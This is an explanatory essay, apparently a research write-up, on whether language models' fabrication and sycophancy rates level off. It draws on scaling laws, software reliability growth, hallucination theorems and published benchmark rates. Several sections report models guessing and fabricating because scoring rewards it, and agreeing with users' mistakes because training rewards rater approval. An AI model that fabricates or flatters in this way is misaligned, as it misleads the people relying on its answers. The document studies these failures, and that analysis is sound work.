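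Another possible sign of a limit is that the best models all get similar scores. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) measures how close together the top five scores on a test are. On most writing tests they are close together and well below the maximum, which Majumdar takes to suggest that the right answer depends on subjective factors. On the mathematics tests where the top scores are close together, they are nearly perfect. But developers using similar methods could also get stuck at the same point for a while and then move past it. For example, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected two or fewer of the 20 impossible beams, but Opus 5.5 rejected more.

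### How a mixture imitates a floor

A mixture of easy and hard cases can also bend the curve, as in the first section's example. In the stronger version below, failures on easy cases start at 9 percentage points and fall by 70% per generation, while failures on hard cases start at 1 point and fall by 10%.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 9% | 2.7% | 0.81% | 0.24% | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
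| Hard cases | 1% | 0.9% | 0.81% | 0.73% | 0.66% | 0.59% | 0.53% |
| Total | 10% | 3.6% | 1.62% | 0.97% | 0.73% | 0.61% | 0.54% |
| Hard cases as a share of failures | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

This series has no floor, but a curve with a floor of 0.62% passes within 0.05 percentage points of each of the first five totals, which is far less than the sampling error with 2,000 prompts. The sixth total is slightly below 0.62%, and the eleventh would be about 0.35%. Even at the eleventh, 2,000 prompts would produce about 7 failures on average, compared with about 12 if the rate were at the floor, and chance could easily produce that difference.

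In the last row, the failures that remain differ in kind from those already fixed, because each generation removes the easy cases much faster than the hard ones. Easy cases go from nine-tenths of the failures to one-tenth in five generations. An easy case might be a wrong date for a famous battle, and a hard one might be a wrong birthday for someone hardly anyone has written about. Most of the early progress came from fixing easy cases, so it is poor evidence of how fast the hard ones will decline. The hard cases fall by 10% per generation, so they take between six and seven generations to halve.

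One way to detect a mixture is to sort the failures by kind and fit a curve to each kind. Researchers have to fix the categories before looking at the results, because they could always find some group of prompts on which the newest model did no better. Sorting also divides an already small number of failures. If the fifth model in this example fails 15 times in 2,000 prompts, 13 or 14 of those failures will be hard cases, and it would take a much larger sample to tell whether they are falling by 10% or not at all.

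### The irreducible term in scaling laws

Researchers who study how a model's training loss falls with size already fit curves with a floor. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A common formula is:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the data. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The last term, E, is the irreducible loss, which remains because no model can predict exactly what a person will write next. According to *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), a straight line on a logarithmic plot approximates the loss well only when the loss is far above E.

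Leaving E out distorts the rest of the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six language models from the Pythia series with and without E. The exponent, which determines how fast the loss falls, differed by nearly a factor of two, and the average squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. Subtracting a guessed E and fitting a straight line to the rest is also unreliable, because it requires a very accurate E, which is often available only from the full fit. The same applies to failure rates, so an analyst should estimate c together with a and k.

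Estimates of E are themselves extrapolations. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte of text, which is 7% lower than the 0.638 achieved by the best model in its comparison. The researchers repeated their analysis with the higher value to see how much the choice mattered, which is good practice. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines the irreducible error separately for each combination of training data and test data, so an estimate of E may not hold if either one changes.

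A floor on training loss doesn't imply a floor on the failure rate. Majumdar points out that many differently written programs can satisfy the same specification. A model can therefore write a correct program every time even if it can't predict the exact text of a particular one.

A curve that fits better with a floor doesn't prove that the floor exists. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes networks that learn to reconstruct a language model's internal signals. The researchers expected the loss to have no floor, because a large enough network could reconstruct the signals perfectly, but the curves fitted substantially better with one. They suspect that some parts of the signal have less structure and improve more slowly with network size. When they trained on pure random noise, doubling the size of the network reduced the loss by only about 3%, compared with about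 16% for real signals from GPT-2. They say that they don't fully understand the result.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) gives a more general account, in which a model learns many separate pieces of knowledge, starting with the most common. Learning a piece lowers its loss from b to a smaller value a. If a is zero, the total loss falls towards zero as a power law. If a is above zero, the total levels off at a, because the model still makes some errors on what it has learned. Unlearned pieces can also keep the total loss high for a long time. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) shows that if importance declines slowly enough from common patterns to rare ones, the rare patterns together keep a significant share of the total weight.

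### Lapses

Psychologists have long had to allow for errors on things that a person can do. In a typical experiment on perception, a volunteer says which of two lights is brighter. Errors become rarer as the difference grows, but they never quite disappear, because the volunteer sometimes blinks or presses the wrong key. A standard formula for the probability of a correct answer is:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)·F(x)

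Here x is the difference in brightness, and γ is the chance of guessing correctly, which is one half with two lights. F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as the difference becomes easier to see. The lapse parameter λ is the error rate that remains when the difference is obvious, so it plays the same role as c.

If the analyst sets λ to zero, a single slip on an obvious trial can make the fitted curve much too shallow, and the volunteer's eyesight will seem worse than it is. Including λ helps only if the experiment has enough very easy trials, because a lapse is the only plausible reason for an error on those. The equivalent for language models would be to test the newest one on many easy prompts.

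Running each prompt several times also helps separate lapses from hard cases. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on 2,000 prompts and an evaluator runs each prompt 20 times. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of failure, the model will fail at least once on about 360 of them. That number drops to 20 if the model always fails on 20 prompts and never fails on the rest.

A volunteer's lapse rate helps predict how often the same volunteer will fail on easier trials. A new model generation is more like a new volunteer, who may be more or less attentive, so evidence that the current model's failures are lapses doesn't show that its successor will lapse as often.

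### Software reliability growth

Software engineering offers a closer parallel. For decades, engineers have used formulas called reliability growth models to predict how a program's failure rate will fall as they fix its faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applied one to test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold between those two points, while the estimated failure rate fell by less than three-quarters.

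Their explanation is the same as for the mixture. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so engineers fix them first, and the faults that remain contribute less to the failure rate. Adams (1984) found evidence for this in large systems. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults he studied caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of running. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, also cite his finding that a small proportion of the hidden faults caused most of the failures in use. A forecast based on the first few fixes would therefore be much too optimistic about the next few.

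The shape of the decline also depends on the horizontal axis. In the experiment behind *Software reliability*, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in a nearly straight line as the number of corrected errors grew. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016), which draws on projects at the engineering company Siemens, assumes a pattern that would produce such a line. If, for example, each fault causes half as many failures as the one before it, the faults' failure rates are in the proportions 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2. Fixing the largest fault leaves a total of 1, and each later fix halves the total again. But a fault that causes half as many failures takes about twice as long to find, so the same program's failure rate falls roughly as 1/t, a power law, when plotted against running time t.

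The choice of axis matters for language models too. If each release took more data, computing power and human effort than the last, a straight line across releases could hide diminishing returns to effort. If developers started releasing small updates more often, each one would remove fewer failures, and the line would bend even though their progress per year had not changed.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, argued that growth models work over the short term but predict poorly over periods much longer than the data. They derived a worst-case bound instead. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ per unit of running time, and engineers fix it as soon as it causes one. (This λ has nothing to do with the lapse parameter.) The chance that the fault survives for a time t is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution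 to the failure rate is then:

λ·e^(−λt)

A fault with a high λ has probably gone by time t, and a fault with a low λ does little harm. The worst case is in between, at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(e·t). With N faults at the start, the expected failure rate after time t can therefore be no higher than:

N/(e·t)

For a set of experimental programs with 31 faults, the bound after 10,000 cycles of use is about one failure every 880 cycles. Bishop and Bloomfield plotted the times between failures for those programs, and most were longer than the bound required. Data from a telephone switching system also followed the general trend, and the system's reliability was sometimes more than ten times better than the bound. But for that system they set N at one and a half times the number of known faults, which they could do only in hindsight. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution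 for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they later derived a less pessimistic bound from evidence about how fault rates are distributed.

The bound requires a finite number of faults, a stable pattern of use, and fixes that leave the other faults alone, and language models don't meet these conditions. Retraining a model can change its behaviour on almost any prompt, and nobody knows how to count its faults. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, in which testing and correction leave the failure rate unchanged. Whether fixing individual failures can lower the rate therefore depends on how many separate causes there are, and a short series of failure rates gives little information about that number.

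Some failure rates in engineering level off because engineers choose not to correct every problem. Reliability engineers use "growth potential" to mean the reliability a system would reach if they found every problem and corrected the ones they had chosen to correct. *Why Reliability Growth?*, a course document, describes it as a direct function of the design and management strategy. A failure rate that levels off for this reason could start falling again if the developer chose to correct more problems.

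Choosing the right growth model early on is also difficult. The Siemens researchers compared their own model with four established ones. On every project at least one of the others predicted better, but theirs performed more evenly across projects. One of the established models was extremely accurate on most projects, but on another its prediction was off by about six times the true value. Littlewood and Strigini recommend running several models on the early data, checking their predictions against what happens next, and trusting only those that have predicted well for that product.

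### A decision rule

It is more useful to ask whether a failure rate has a floor high enough to matter than whether its floor is exactly zero. No finite series of measurements can prove that the floor is zero, and no curve fit can distinguish a true floor from a decline too slow to see. The rule below allows three verdicts, and the default is "cannot tell".

1. Before seeing the newest model's results, choose the lowest floor that would change your decision, and call it m.
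2. Fit the formula with c to all the earlier generations. Record what failure rate it predicts for the newest model, and what the formula without c predicts.
3. Add the newest model, fit again, and work out the range of floors that the data allow.
4. Say "falling below m" if the whole range is below m and at least one of the two recorded predictions was within two sampling errors of the result. There may still be a floor, but it is too low to affect the decision.
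5. Say "levelled off" if the range excludes zero and reaches m or higher, and the formula with c predicted the newest result better. Label errors must also be too few to explain the plateau, and each main kind of remaining failure must have stopped falling when counted separately.
6. In every other case, say "cannot tell". Give the range of floors and estimate how many more prompts or generations it would take to narrow it.

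Suppose m is 1%. After five generations, both series in the worked example get "cannot tell", because the data allow floors from zero to well above 1%. After seven, the series without a floor gets "falling below m", because the data allow a floor of at most about 0.6%. The series with a floor gets "levelled off" if it passes the other checks. The mixture of easy and hard cases also looks level when m is 0.5%, but it fails the last check in step 5 if the evaluator has enough data to see that the failure rate on the hard cases is still falling.

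"Levelled off" describes only the models tested so far. A claim that future models will not get below the same level needs an explanation of what would stop them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) makes such a claim. Five models checked 346 false figures from a system of cooperating AI agents and missed between 13% and 49% of them. The researchers call the limit structural, because a model that judges only whether a number is plausible can't catch a plausible wrong one without access to the true value. That is a good argument for models without such access, but the large differences between the five models don't show where the miss rate would stop. A stronger test would count how many of the figures that the best model missed were plausible.

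Applying the rule to many kinds of failure at once requires a stricter threshold. A test with a 5% error rate will find about one floor by chance among 20 series that have none. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* corrects for the same problem when comparing ten pairs of models. A stricter threshold also makes real floors harder to detect, so with five releases and 2,000 prompts each, the answer will usually be "cannot tell".

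## Why a failure rate might stop falling

Better engineering could remove some causes of a plateau, such as a model's lack of access to the right documents. Other causes lie in the training objective, the quantity that training increases or reduces, and a more capable model with the same objective may fail just as often. There may also be limits that no developer could remove, even in principle. A plateau caused by the objective is the most worrying kind for alignment, because it means developers are training for something other than what they want.

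### Facts the model never learned

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) shows why a model would make things up even if every sentence in its training text were true. The paper's theorem is about base models, which are the product of pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

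A base model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only reciting its training documents. Either model would imitate the text as a whole poorly, so the theorem has to show that a model that imitates it well makes errors.

The proof starts by turning text generation into a classification problem. In a test that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, a classifier sees one response at a time and has to label it valid or erroneous. Half of the responses are valid and come from the training distribution, and the other half are picked at random from the set E of all plausible errors. Any language model can be used as the classifier if we label a response valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E. We call the set of responses above this threshold A.

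The classifier can make two kinds of mistake:

- It accepts the errors that are in A. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so if A contains 10% of all possible errors, the model writes those errors at least 10% of the time.
- It rejects the valid responses that are outside A. If much of the training text is outside A, then a model that imitates the text well must also write many responses outside A. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones among them add up to at most |V|/|E|, where |V| is the number of valid responses. The rest are errors.

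Each half of the test counts for half of the classifier's error rate, so the two shares add up to twice that rate. The result is:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the Is-It-Valid test. The last term, δ, is the difference between the shares of the model's output and of the training text that are in A. It measures calibration, like comparing a weather forecaster's average forecast with how often it rained. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities in A up or down would make the model imitate the training text better.

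If a birthday never appeared in training, the model has no information about it and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, slightly below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will face such questions. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Facts that appear only once are called singletons, so the singleton rate here is 20%. By Turing's estimate, the next birthday to come up also has a 20% chance of being missing from the training set. The model may well have memorised the singletons themselves, but they matter because they indicate how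 many other facts are missing.

For facts with no pattern to learn, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 possible wrong dates and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million. The paper's rule of thumb that a base model will get at least 20% of such facts wrong therefore holds only if the training set is very large. The paper also gives a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so the singleton rate is close to the best achievable error rate.

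The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Relaxing these assumptions would probably raise the error rate. The most important assumption is calibration, and a model can avoid the bound by abstaining, which violates that assumption. A model that always writes "I don't know" has all of its output in A, while most of the training text is outside A. This makes δ so large that the bound falls to zero or below. Post-training can move a model in this direction because its objective is no longer only imitation. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the post-trained model was much less so.

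More training text, a search tool or abstention could each reduce fabrication from missing knowledge. Search sometimes finds nothing, and the model may still guess. New people and events will also keep creating facts that no training set contains, which limits how many questions a model can answer correctly from memory. But a model could abstain instead of guessing, so missing knowledge doesn't set a minimum rate of wrong answers. If fabrication from this cause levels off above zero, that suggests the engineering is immature.

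A failure rate can also level off because a model can't use information it has. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and reliably counted one. Older models had stricter limits. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the "she" or "he" is at the start of the sentence. If the two cases are equally common, every trigram model gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it trains on. Developers avoided this floor by building a different kind of model.

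### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess even when they could abstain because of how developers score them. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed reward guessing by giving nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score less than a fair answer containing a fabrication.

They propose telling the model in the prompt that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. Suppose the model's confidence, its chance of being right, is q. It should answer if the expected score is above zero:

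q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. The model should therefore answer only if its confidence is above t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points. Under ordinary scoring t is zero, so the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

The table shows how much the threshold matters for an invented model that is asked 100 questions. The questions fall into five groups of 20, for which the model's confidence is 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 10%. In each group, its confidence matches the share of questions it would answer correctly.

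| Threshold t | 0 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 47 | 35 | 19 |
| Wrong | 43 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 43% | 22% | 13% | 5% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every column, but its wrong answers fall from 43 in the first column to one in the last. The observed fabrication rate is therefore partly the developer's choice. If the rate levels off, the developer may have settled on a trade-off between wrong answers and abstentions. A developer might not choose the lowest rate available, because the model gives 38 fewer correct answers in the last column than in the first.

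A floor with this cause comes from a part of the training objective that developers know how to change. The obstacle is partly commercial, because a model that abstains more will drop down any leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. The model must also estimate accurately how likely it is to be right, and answer or abstain accordingly. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by stating several confidence thresholds and comparing the right and wrong answers at each. They support their account with a proof about expected scores and the review of tests. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules and compare how often they fabricate.

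### Claims that errors are unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to have proved, in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that language models must fabricate whatever anyone does. If they are right, better scoring would not help. They treat a language model as a computable function, one that a computer program could carry out, and the truth as another function that gives the one correct output for every input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one input wrong.

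Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models, at every stage of training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and number all possible questions in the same way. They then define the correct answer to each question to be different from the answer given by the model with the same number, so every model gets at least one question wrong.

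The result is stronger if the correct answer to each question n differs from the answers of all the models from 0 to n. Every model then makes infinitely many errors. Model 5, for example, is wrong on question 5 and on every question after it.

The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers by checking what the models would answer and choosing something else. Facts such as people's birthdays and the rules of arithmetic don't depend on what models answer. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to models with external knowledge, such as a search engine or database.

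They have a more practical argument about tasks that take too long to compute. One example is listing every string of a given length made from two characters. There are more than a billion such strings of length 30, and the number doubles with each extra character. Existing models can't complete the list for every length, because their running time grows much more slowly than the number of strings. This is a limit in principle on what such a model can do, but the model can recognise that the task is too long and decline. Kalai and colleagues likewise count "I don't know" as a valid response to a request to break a strong code.

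A model can keep making new errors forever even if its failure rate has no floor above zero. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, similarly reply to Xu and colleagues that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users see one only about once in a million questions.

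Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed, some training method can make the probability of an error as small as desired, given enough training examples with correct answers. Their method is a program that memorises the examples and looks up each question, which they present only as a device for the proof. The amount of data needed could be enormous, since an alphabet of 27 characters allows about 4 × 10²⁸ possible questions of length 20. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assuming something about the structure of language or the truth. Their result is therefore a good reply to the claim that computability imposes a minimum error rate above zero, but it is not evidence that real developers can get close to zero.

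Majumdar gives a different argument, which depends on what the prompt leaves out. His reliability ceiling for a task is:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much the prompt reduces it. If four targets are equally likely and the prompt rules out two, it resolves one of the two bits of uncertainty, so R* is one half. A model that sees only the prompt cannot recover more information about the target than the prompt contains, however large the model is.

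Majumdar divides the gap below a perfect score of 1 into two parts. The resolvable part can be closed with more context. For example, a user who asks about phones might mean landlines but get an answer about mobiles, which a clarifying question would fix. The subjective part remains because people disagree about what a good output is, as they do about poems. He classes factual questions as resolvable, so his theory sets no permanent minimum rate of fabrication. His comparison of the top scores on each test gives this some support. On ambiguous question-answering tests such as Natural Questions, the best models have similar scores well below the maximum, while on simpler factual tests their scores are higher and still vary.

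His ceiling measures how well the output could match one particular target, rather than how often it fails, and many different poems might satisfy the same reader. Whether the ceiling implies failures depends on how much variation is acceptable, so he has to introduce a separate tolerance. The argument is more relevant to social sycophancy, where people may disagree about how much praise is too much. A sycophancy rate could level off because the graders disagree, even if the model's behaviour would satisfy most of them.

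Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, accept that no finite set of fixes can cover every kind of failure across all possible uses. They add that this describes the worst case, and that the uncovered failures may be extremely rare in total. Someone deploying a model cares about a bounded use, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction with fixed tools and standards. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that a limited number of failure types keep recurring in such a setting. They cite a study of programming tests in which two types of error made up 86% of failures.

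Their formula for the number of fixes that would be enough is:

m ≥ |C|^(1 − ε/e)

|C| is the number of failure types, e is the current error rate on difficult decisions, and ε is the target. Suppose there are 17 types, the number in one of the catalogues they cite, and the current error rate is 10%. Getting it down to 2% takes 10 fixes, 1% takes 13, and 0.1% takes all 17. A low target therefore depends on finding the rare types as well as the common ones. By Arbuzov and colleagues' own estimate, finding five more types requires about 15 times as many observed failures.

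The formula relies on an assumed distribution of failures and on fixes that each eliminate a whole type of failure. The paper treats the catalogue of failure types as finite or effectively capped but doesn't prove that it is. It acknowledges that nobody has published the measurements needed to show how quickly new types appear, and that its framework is untested on AI agents. Some failure types can be eliminated completely, though. Software that blocks every output that would break a required format, for example, guarantees a format error rate of zero. Universal impossibility results therefore have little bearing on bounded tasks, but a developer has to measure whether a particular task has a manageable number of failure types.

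### Training on approval

Sycophancy needs a different explanation, because a model that can answer a question correctly may still agree with a user who gets it wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is usually suspected as the cause. In this kind of post-training, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards.

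In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing records of people comparing model responses and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic response to a correct one. Some sycophancy was already present before models were trained on such preferences, so this training is probably not its only source.

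A standard formula shows how training can amplify a small preference. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to:

old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose there are only two possible responses, agreeing with a user's mistake or correcting it. Let Δ be the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. The odds of agreeing then change as follows:

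new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

If raters prefer agreement 55% of the time, a typical reward model sets Δ to ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The table starts with a model that agrees with 20% of mistakes. With a lower β, training can change the model more.

| | Before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer agreement 55% of the time | 20% | 41% | 65% | 93% |
| Raters prefer correction 55% of the time | 20% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
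| 5% of conversations like the first row, 95% like the second | 20% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 5.1% |

Agreement starts out as a minority of responses. A slight preference for agreement raises it to nearly all responses (first row), while an equally slight preference for correction almost eliminates it (second row).

The sycophancy rate in the last row has a true floor. Suppose raters mostly reward correction, but reward agreement in the 5% of conversations where the subject is sensitive or the mistake is hard to spot. Stronger training reduces sycophancy overall, and the rate approaches 5% from above. Someone who tracked only the overall rate would not see that sycophancy is getting much worse in that 5%. Real training is messier, since there are many possible responses and training may never reach the best policy. But the example shows how a sycophancy rate could stop falling after several generations,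 even if the models keep getting better at what developers train them to do.

Because this floor comes from the training objective, removing it would require a different reward. More data of the same kind would only make the model reproduce the preference more accurately. Developers could instead give raters more time and better sources, use experts where mistakes are hard to spot, or penalise agreement that depends on the user's stated opinion.

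### Consistent and random errors

Running each prompt several times, which helps to separate lapses from hard cases, also separates consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, from random ones, where the answers vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to ask whether capable models are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split error into two parts:

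error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance.

Suppose an automatic check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a model's code passes in 24 of 30 attempts. The average is 0.8, so bias² is 0.2², or 0.04. The total error is 0.2, so variance is 0.16, and the error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 80%. If the code had passed in only 6 attempts, the error-incoherence would be 20%.

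Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from which they sampled 5,700 questions. They also used SWE-bench Verified and questions about a model's own attitudes to safety, such as how it would react to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and knowledge questions, they varied both the worked examples in the prompt and the random seed.

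Across these tasks, errors were more random on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. To control for difficulty, for each GPQA question the researchers compared answers that followed more reasoning than usual with answers that followed less. Accuracy was similar, but the errors after longer reasoning were considerably more random. The same pattern appeared in the programming tasks.

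As Qwen3 models got larger, they made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy and did not appear in Llama 3 models on MMLU. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

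Error-incoherence can rise simply because the failure rate falls. If a model fails a pass-or-fail check with probability r on every attempt, bias² is r² and variance is r(1 − r), so error-incoherence is 1 − r. When r falls from 50% to 10%, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, even though the model has become more reliable. The measure is therefore better for describing the remaining failures than for showing that a model has become more erratic.

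Random errors are often easier to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several o4-mini answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the code example, averaging eight results would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.02 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.06. Averaging more results could never bring the total error below 0.04, which is the part due to bias. Averaging is also impractical when a model acts in the world, because it often can't undo one attempt before making another.

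Random errors don't always mean that the model could get the answer right. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai because it didn't know the date, and averaging them would not have helped. When a model doesn't know the answer, disagreement between its answers is useful mainly as a signal to abstain. Consistent errors can also mislead. If the answer key is wrong and a model gives the correct answer every time, the model will look biased. The researchers assume that their answer keys contain no mistakes of this kind.

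Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. However, they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training objective matched the intended one reasonably well. They worry that where the two differ, as when models are trained for approval, the mismatch will account for most of the error as capable models eliminate the rest. Their results therefore provide little reassurance about sycophancy.

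### Finding the cause of a plateau

The causes predict different responses to a change in the test, so an evaluator can often tell them apart without waiting for another model.

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that supports it | What the floor points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Put the relevant document in the prompt | Most failures disappear | Immature engineering |
| Scores that reward guessing | State a penalty for wrong answers | Wrong answers fall and abstentions rise | Training objective |
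| Ambiguous prompts | Say what the user meant | Most failures disappear | Immature engineering |
| Subjective standards | Have several people grade the same responses | Graders disagree about the same cases | Limit in principle |
| Tasks too long to compute | Use smaller versions of the same task | Failures disappear below a certain size | Limit in principle, unless the model can abstain |
| Training on approval | Reverse the user's stated opinion | The answer reverses too | Training objective |
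| Random errors | Run each prompt 30 times | Most prompts that ever fail do so only occasionally | Usually immature engineering |

These tests are better at confirming a cause than ruling one out. DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew, so a model trained to guess may also ignore a stated penalty for wrong answers. Failures can also have several causes at once. If adding a document to the prompt removes 70% of the failures, the evaluator should repeat the other tests on the remaining 30%, because their cause determines where the rate will level off.

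A floor caused by missing knowledge or random error is little evidence of how hard alignment is, even if the floor is hard to remove. A floor caused by the scoring rule shows that developers have been rewarding the wrong thing, but they can write a better rule for questions with known answers. A floor caused by rewarding raters' approval is harder to fix because the reward depends on what raters can recognise. As models take on work that few people can check, raters will miss more mistakes, and training will reward more responses that merely look right.

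## What the fabrication data show

Most published fabrication rates fall from one model generation to the next. However, the longest series with the same questions and grader throughout covers only three generations, which is too few to show whether the rates level off above zero. A single model's rate can range from under 1% to well over half, depending on the test's questions and its definition of failure.

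### Why rates of 1% and 60% coexist

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025. In one of several very different tests of the model, OpenAI gives it prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations and uses a grading model with web access to check the responses for factual errors. According to the news site Aigazine, the model's system card reports errors in 0.8% of claims and at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. The broadcaster Samaa TV also gives the 5.8% figure, which it says is with web search on, and gives 10.9% with it off.

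*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, with 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A grading model fetches each source and fails the claim if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support it. In programming, a response fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The overall failure rate is an unweighted average across the four subjects, so it combines three rates measured per claim with one measured per response.

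| Test of GPT-5.2 Thinking | Unit | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts, search on | Claim | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT prompts, search on | Response | 5.8% |
| ChatGPT prompts, search off | Response | 10.9% |
| HalluHard, search on | Claim (response in programming) | 38.2% |
| HalluHard, search off | Claim (response in programming) | 53.8% |
| Charts with the image removed, strict format | Question | 88.8% |

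Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed 60.0% of the time on HalluHard without search and 30.2% of the time with search, the lowest rate of any configuration Fan and colleagues tested.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Half of HalluHard's research questions are about papers with only 5 to 30 citations. LongFact, an older test that asks for long factual answers, mostly covers subjects that are well documented online. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, gpt-5-thinking has hallucination rates of 1.1% and 1.4% on LongFact's two parts. On HalluHard, also without search, it failed 64.8% of the time. A large gap remains even when both sets of questions are about law. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search on ordinary ChatGPT prompts about law and regulation. The same model with search failed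 35.6% of the time on HalluHard's legal questions.

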